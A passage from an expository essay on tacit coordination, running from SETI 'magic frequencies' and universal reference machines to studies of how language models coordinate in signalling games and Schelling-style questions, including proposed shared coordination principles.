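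| 2 | 2,841 MHz |
| e | 3,861 MHz |
| π | 4,462 MHz |
| 2π | 8,925 MHz |

Blair, Norris and colleagues (1991), in *A Test for the Interstellar Contact Channel Hypothesis in SETI*, searched at π times the frequency of the hydrogen line. Motion shifts a signal's frequency, so they also had to decide whose motion the sender would correct for. Their 1,280 channels covered three possibilities: the Earth, the centre of mass of the Solar System and that of the target star's system. Zadnik, Winterflood and colleagues (1996), in *Interstellar Communication Channel Search of 49 Target Stars*, tried both π and 2π times the hydrogen frequency, among other combinations. Mathematicians haven't settled which of those two numbers is more basic, and some argue that a single symbol for 2π would shorten many formulas.

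Physical constants seem to offer a way to avoid such choices. In 1900 Max Planck used them to define units of measurement that, he wrote, would mean the same to extraterrestrials. Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, starts from the frequency these units define, which is far too high to use, and repeatedly multiplies it by the fine-structure constant. This constant is a pure number, about 1/137, that measures the strength of electromagnetism. The multiplication gives a widely spaced series of frequencies that Wright calls a comb, with radio frequencies at 190.9 MHz and 26.2 GHz.

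However, physicists use two versions of Planck's constant, ħ and h, where h = 2πħ. Wright's main list uses ħ. With h throughout, the same formula gives about 44.6 MHz and 38.4 GHz. Wright notes that many physicists like ħ because it saves writing 2π so often, while astronomers tend to prefer h. Both groups want short formulas but start from different notations.

Two real proposals, made independently, came close to matching. *Alternative Standard Frequencies for Interstellar Communication* (2017) uses the speed of light, the size of the hydrogen atom and the fine-structure constant to arrive at 2,556.8 MHz. Wright, who learned of this work only after publishing, had included half that figure, 1,278 MHz, in an alternative list. The two formulas contain the same constants raised to the same powers, but Wright's has an extra factor of ½, so someone listening only at one frequency would have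 missed a signal sent at the other.

Wright wishes for a measure of how concisely one can express a quantity, shared by all traditions of physics and mathematics. This is much the same as wishing for a canonical machine.

### What searchers do instead

Searchers have mostly responded by reducing the need to guess correctly. The SETI League, an organisation of amateur and professional searchers, says that since nobody knows which frequency aliens would choose, searchers have to monitor all the candidates. Better receivers have made this practical by increasing the number of channels astronomers can examine at once from one, when the search began, to about ten billion. *Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence with the Square Kilometre Array* (2014) notes that this wide coverage reduces the need to consider "magic frequencies".

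Guessing a frequency still has some value. In a search of billions of channels, random noise will look like a signal in some of them, so astronomers have to ignore anything faint. Wright estimates that a search at only two or three frequencies could detect signals several times weaker. He also suggests looking for sets of evenly spaced frequencies, whatever the spacing, since a sender who wanted to be found might transmit at many frequencies at once. The sender, the receiver or both can make up for their lack of agreement by trying more options, which takes more equipment and power but doesn't require anyone to know which option is simplest.

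Searchers still use focal points to decide where and when to look, because nobody can watch the whole sky all the time. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (2026) and *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) describe searches with the Allen Telescope Array in California that look directly away from the Sun. An observer in that direction would see the Earth halfway through crossing the Sun's face. Both sides can work out that moment from the same positions in space, whatever notation they use. There are several other possible focal points, and some people have suggested timing signals by supernovae. No search has yet confirmed a signal, so nobody knows whether any of these focal points works.

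### Shared habits

People produced all this evidence, which weakens it. They invented Turing machines, cellular automata and tag systems, and decided how to start them and read their output. Minsky searched machines in a format Turing had devised. Everyone who has proposed a frequency learned physics on Earth. When two of these machines or proposals agree, it may be because their designers had similar habits. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) considers hydrogen the most economical choice but allows that aliens with different "cognitive maps" might pick a frequency that means nothing to us.

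Shared habits should make agreement more likely, so disagreement is more informative than agreement. Physicists with much the same training arrived at frequencies that differ by factors of 2 and 2π, and the machines in the 2009 study gave nearly unrelated rankings of seven-bit strings. Players with less in common seem unlikely to agree more closely.

Zenil and Delahaye included one source that nobody designed, DNA from 100 human genes, although people chose how to translate its four letters into 0s and 1s. They used four different translations and combined the counts. For four-bit strings, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.39 with that of the cellular automata, but only 0.07 with that of the Turing machines. For seven-bit strings, the figures were 0.12 and 0.03. They see their results as a sign that simple rules govern much of the physical world, but correlations this weak give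 two strangers little reason to expect their rankings to put the same thing first.

Relying on shared habits is a problem only when the players might not share them. In 2006, an American television programme sent teams of people who had never met to find one another in New York, without telling them where to go. Wright recounts that they found one another within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square.

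## Sharing a machine without a canonical one: agreements and language models

The television contestants in New York didn't have to work out which meeting place was canonical, because they shared a culture and expected one another to think of the same landmarks. Similarly, two players who measure simplicity on the same machine will rank a menu the same way, even if the choice of machine is arbitrary. They might share a machine because somebody agreed on it beforehand, or because similar training gave them a similar sense of what is simple.

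### Simplicity relative to what you already know

Ebtekar and colleagues measure how accessible a piece of information is to a particular reasoner by the length of the shortest pointer that leads her to it. They don't look for an absolute measure of simplicity, because universal priors can take arbitrary values on short sequences. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with no other resources has to write out the whole play, which takes more than a million bits. Someone with the right software needs only a compressed file, and someone with an internet connection needs only a one-line download command. For a reader who knows where to find a copy, the 14 characters "Text of Hamlet" are enough, which is 112 bits.

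They use the term "information vantage point" for everything a reasoner can draw on, and write it as U^q. U is a universal machine, and q is an endless string of stored data that U can consult. If the reasoner is a program running on a computer, U might be the command line, and q the contents of the disks plus a snapshot of the web. The reasoner's measure of simplicity counts the bits in a program, but not the stored data that the program looks up.

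For a single reasoner, this removes most of the worry about choosing the wrong language. If q contains a Python interpreter, a program that uses Python needs only the interpreter's address, which might take 20 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a reasoner who predicts from U^q can't do much worse than a rival unless the rival has information about the data that q lacks. If the rival has 30 bits of such information, the reasoner's total logarithmic loss is at most about 30 bits higher than the rival's, plus a constant that depends only on U. No short program can reliably create the missing information, even with random numbers.

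The guarantee doesn't extend to choices that are simply right or wrong, like pulling a lever. On a sequence built by Putnam's method, a reasoner who always names the digit she thinks more likely is wrong every time, although at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally.

### A "Schelling point" machine

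In an appendix, Ebtekar and colleagues move from one person to many, each with a different store of data q but probably with some knowledge in common. They suggest that everyone could agree on a "Schelling point" machine U, and they would choose one that is accessible from physics and keeps the constants in their theorems small. Each person could still write programs in any language by keeping an interpreter for it in q. If people already have several machines in common, everyone can store interpreters for all of them at the start of q and reach each one by a short address.

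Which machine gets the shortest address hardly matters for prediction, but it can change which lever has the shortest description when two players are choosing one. Suppose lever 3 has an 8-bit program on machine V, lever 7 has an 8-bit program on machine W, and every other program for a lever is longer. If V has the address 0 and W has the address 10, lever 3 takes 9 bits in total and lever 7 takes 10. Swapping the addresses gives lever 7 the shorter total, and addresses of equal length produce a tie.

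The private stores cause a bigger problem. Suppose two players who have agreed on U must name the same play. One player's q has *Hamlet* at the first address and the other's has *Macbeth*, so each finds a different play simplest. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, a machine with a finite store is equivalent to another universal machine with that store built in. The players therefore have different reference machines, even though they both use U. To rank the plays the same way, they would have to ignore their private stores and use either U alone or U with a store that both know they share.

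More information usually helps a predictor, with exceptions such as a library of every possible book, where directions to a book would be as long as the book itself. But a player trying to match a partner benefits only from information the partner also has, because anything else in q may make an option look simple to that player alone.

Even players with the same machine and the same records can use the records differently. Suppose two players have seen the same long run of zeros. If one treats the run as the beginning of a sequence, the probability they give to the next digit being 1 shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. If the other puts the run in q and starts predicting afresh, their probability never falls below some fixed positive number. Ebtekar and colleagues regard both methods as reasonable for different purposes, so an agreement to share records would also have to cover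 how the players use those records.

### What one agreement buys

Suppose a group of developers settles on U with an empty store. They also need to agree on how to write an option as a string of bits, how long to search for programs and what to do about ties. Once they do, their agents will rank any menu of distinguishable options identically, including menus nobody had thought of when they made the agreement.

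An obvious objection is that this proposal relies on prior agreement, which choosing the simplest option was meant to make unnecessary. People who can agree on a machine could have agreed on lever 3 instead. The objection seems decisive if the proposal is meant to explain how complete strangers coordinate. Infinitely many machines are candidates for the Schelling point, so strangers who had to pick one would face a larger version of their original problem.

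Defenders can reply that one small agreement is cheaper than many. Naming one of ten levers takes 3.3 bits, so for a single game it is much cheaper to agree on the lever. Settling 1,000 different games with ten options each would take about 3,300 bits, and the players would have to know all the games in advance. If agreeing on binary lambda calculus costs about 200 bits, the length of its self-interpreter, the agreement pays for itself after about 60 games and still works for games that don't exist yet. (This leaves out the cost of agreeing on how to encode the options.)

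This would be a better reply if simplicity were the only rule this cheap.

 

Developers could instead agree on a hash function, which turns any string into a fixed but random-looking number, and tell every agent to pick the option with the largest number. That would settle just as many menus. A computer can calculate a hash in a fraction of a second, whereas no algorithm can calculate description length in general. Two options would also almost never have the same hash. The appendix to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* makes a similar point about salience. If two players score the options identically, adding the same random noise to both players' scores breaks any ties.

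Simplicity has one advantage over a hash in that it can survive small mistakes in the agreement. If one player's software puts an extra space after each option, all of that player's hash numbers change and the players will match only by chance. The description lengths might change by only a few bits, so an option with a large margin would stay first. But on a short menu, a few bits could change the winner.

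Solomonoff eventually stopped wanting an objective machine. In *Algorithmic Probability: Theory and Applications* (2009), he treats choosing a reference machine as how a reasoner brings in prior knowledge. This fits Sterkenburg's point that choosing a machine amounts to choosing starting weights. On this view, people who know different things should use different machines. That is sensible for someone predicting alone, but two players can then expect their machines to agree only as far as their backgrounds do.

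### What neural networks find simple

Language models have unusually similar backgrounds. They are neural networks, which learn by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, to fit examples. Their developers train them on overlapping collections of text.

Training examples alone never determine what a network learns. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18, where counting starts again at 0 after 18. Suppose a learner sees that a function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and must predict what it does to 0. The rule "return the number unchanged" gives 0. The formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits the three examples, but gives 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit them, and these are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. A learner that confidently answers 0 must have preferred some functions to others before it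 saw any examples.

Several results suggest that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2025 that deep networks have "an inbuilt Occam's razor". When they set a network's weights at random, simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones, by enough to offset the much greater number of complex functions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings produce functions that much narrower networks can compute. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the overall size of the weights, a standard technique, already strongly favours functions with short programs.

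But the network's design may affect which functions count as simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes an argument that the preference comes from one common component, the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. According to this argument, the preference suits image classification but not tabular data. If so, a network's design acts rather like a reference machine, and developers who choose different components may build in different preferences.

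*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* also objects that nobody has proved a link between this kind of simplicity and successful generalisation. This is a serious gap in a theory of learning, but it matters less for coordination, because a shared preference helps players match whether or not it leads them to the truth. A more important limitation is that these results concern the functions networks learn from examples, not the conventions a trained language model will choose when it reads about a new game. Researchers have to test those choices directly.

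### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested models on nine games. In two, the players must take different roles to get through a narrow tunnel or across a fragile bridge. Five involve signalling, either once or over ten rounds, and in the other two both players choose at the same time. The models acted either as *text agents*, which read a description of the game and choose one move at a time, or as *code agents*, which each write a program with a complete plan for both players. To test two code agents together, the researchers ran one player's part from each program. They explained this test in the instructions and told the models to aim for a high score with independently developed partners.

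The game with the cat, the dog and the light also lets either player back out, which gives these possible scores:

| What happens | Joint score |
|---|---|
| Alice ends the game at once | 1 |
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal he sees | 5 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob reads it as she meant | 10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob reads it the other way | −10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |

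Suppose Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice meant with probability p. Using the light then scores 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. This is more than the safe score of 5 only if p is above 3/4, so Alice needs to be fairly sure of Bob's reading before she uses the light.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 interpreted the light in opposite ways. According to Gemini's written reasoning, neither signal was inherently better, but it then paired turning on the light with the first animal mentioned. GPT-5.2 treated the light as an active warning and linked it to the dog. "Pair the first with the first" and "a light is a warning" are both short, sensible rules, but they lead to opposite answers.

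The code agents' average scores in the same game, given in the table, show how far this problem extends. The middle column's figures are rough because they come from only three pairs of programs per model.

| Model | Both parts from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
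| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each wrote programs that nearly always matched others by the same model but did badly with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's programs did much worse at matching each other, so even identical training didn't reliably lead to one convention.

Many code agents relied on the order of the words. They put cat before dog and on before off, so "on" means cat. Others treated off and on as the binary digits 0 and 1, so "off" means cat. Strict alphabetical order also gives this second reading, because "off" comes before "on". The German names of the animals come in the opposite order alphabetically, so an agent that paired them in that order with on and off would make "on" mean dog.

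### Playing against a copy

If a model consistently picks out the same signal as natural, it should do well when told that its partner is a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions saying that the same model was playing both roles. Before this, GPT-5.2 as Alice had removed the wall in about 75% of cases. Afterwards, it did so in only about 5% and usually turned on the light whichever animal Alice saw, so Bob could do no better than guess.

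Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog, but did so only about half the time with the added sentence. They had no consistent idea of a natural signal, although they behaved as if they did. This is probably because a text agent considers only the animal in front of it. Whether Alice sees a cat or a dog, she can persuade herself with an equally good argument that "on" naturally means that animal. GPT-5.2 avoided this problem when it wrote programs, perhaps because a program has to cover both animals at once.

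The models' choices also changed with wording that didn't affect the payoffs. When the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often. Rewording might also change a description length measured on a fixed machine, but the safe choice in this game doesn't depend on what the signals are called.

More thinking had mixed effects. For GPT-5 mini, raising the reasoning effort from low to high reduced the average score from 3.23 to 0.86, and the researchers found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to imagine a convention that nobody had established. Newer, larger models improved with effort, though by very different amounts. The table shows how often they removed the wall as Alice:

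| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

In Alice's half of the game, the newest models tested still often relied on a signal, but these figures don't measure how often their partners would have understood it.

### When a shared habit works

The models did much better in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. In this game, each player gets a card numbered 1 or 2, and the first player chooses A, B or C. Choosing B is safe and earns 8 if the second player responds sensibly. The first player can instead use A and C to signal which card she holds, and either pairing of letters with cards earns 10 if both players follow it.

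Hayler and colleagues found that code agents written by different models averaged 9.53 in this game. The agents independently paired A with 1 and C with 2. Learning methods that ignore names can't use this convention, so the best they can score is 8. The game has almost the same structure as the one with the cat and the dog, so the difference probably comes from the labels. Letters and numbers each have one very familiar order, but there are at least two plausible ways to order on and off.

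The same habit lowered scores in the original version of Tiny Hanabi, whose payoffs make A for 2 and C for 1 the only signals that guarantee 10. Some agents followed the payoffs and others the alphabet, and programs by different models averaged 6.48, less than the 8 they could have got by playing safe. In another game, one lever was worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, while a big red arrow marked a different lever. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever worth more, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Both levers were easy to identify, but the players hadn't agreed whether to go by the payoff or the arrow.

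Text agents did well when they could use a habit from ordinary conversation. In the game Hint-Guess, one player, the hinter, knows which of her partner's cards is the target and must hint at it by showing a card from her own hand. Suppose the partner holds a red 1 and a blue 2, and the hinter holds a red 1 and a green 3. If the target is the blue 2, the hinter should show the green 3, because she would have shown the red 1 if the target were the red 1. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned this way when paired with one another and did about as well as people. This is good evidence that models from different companies can share a useful convention without an explicit agreement.

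Knowing a convention isn't always enough to coordinate, however. Human players of the card game Hanabi have a rule called the Good Touch Principle, under which they give hints only about cards that they want their partners to play. In a small version of the game, a common failure occurred when the player receiving a hint assumed that this rule applied and the player giving the hint didn't. Training can teach two models the same conventions and still leave each unsure which ones the other will use.

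### Questions without a right answer

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* compares more than 20 models with people on questions much like Schelling's. The human answers come from experiments that Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010, with 14 questions in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. The main comparison uses Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, and OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-oss models. These are all older or smaller than the leading models that Hayler and colleagues tested. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

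The models agreed with one another more often than people did when told simply to pick an option. When told to coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to choose options that were central in some way, while people also drew on other features and on their culture. Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families, as expected if shared training matters.

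More reasoning didn't help here either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then chose the first item on the list. The order was random, so this rule couldn't help it match a partner with a differently ordered list. A related problem is that two models that always choose option A will match every time, but only because they share a preference for the label. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) guards against this by running one coordination game twice and swapping which player benefits from which option.

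Asking the models for the option most salient to humans had little effect, but asking for the one most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above on both sets of questions. The models apparently already shared enough cultural knowledge, but needed the same instruction to use it.

### Agreeing on principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and include it in every agent's instructions. Under their handwritten version, an agent should reject any plan that depends on a signalling convention when another would work just as well, or on roles that the players could swap. Like an agreed reference machine, the text mentions no particular game and can apply to many. But agents following it avoid arbitrary conventions, whereas a reference machine is meant to help them choose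 one.

In the game with the cat and the dog, the text worked as intended. The researchers tested every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, with five games for each. The pairs' average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the text, but every pair scored exactly 5 with it. Showing the models examples of good play from three other games was much less reliable. When text agents played copies of themselves, the principles reduced the rate of serious failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

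The principles also stopped agents from using conventions that had been working:

| Game and players | Average score without the principles | Average score with them |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog, programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed, programs by different models | 9.53 | 7.10 |
| Ten rounds of signalling, GPT-5.2 with a copy | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Ten rounds of signalling, Grok 4.1 Fast with a copy | 95.8 | 50.0 |

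Over ten rounds, two players can establish what a signal means early and use it for the rest of the game. With the principles in their instructions, the agents chose the safe option in every round and earned 5 each time. On the fragile bridge, where the players must take different roles, some pairs got stuck because each player waited for the other to go first. Players following the principles should be wary of assuming who takes which role.

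Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search for a better text. The model found one about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten text, which tells agents to prefer actions that would be reasonable under several interpretations by their partner. This version improved on the handwritten one for Grok 4.1 Fast and brought modest gains between different models, but it didn't make other models' programs more consistent with their own.

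Developers could try to recover the lost points by adding a convention to the text, such as "pair letters and numbers in order". This would lead to the full 10 points in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, but in the original Tiny Hanabi it would lead every agent to the lower-scoring pairing. Developers would therefore also have to specify in the text when the payoffs take priority over alphabetical order.
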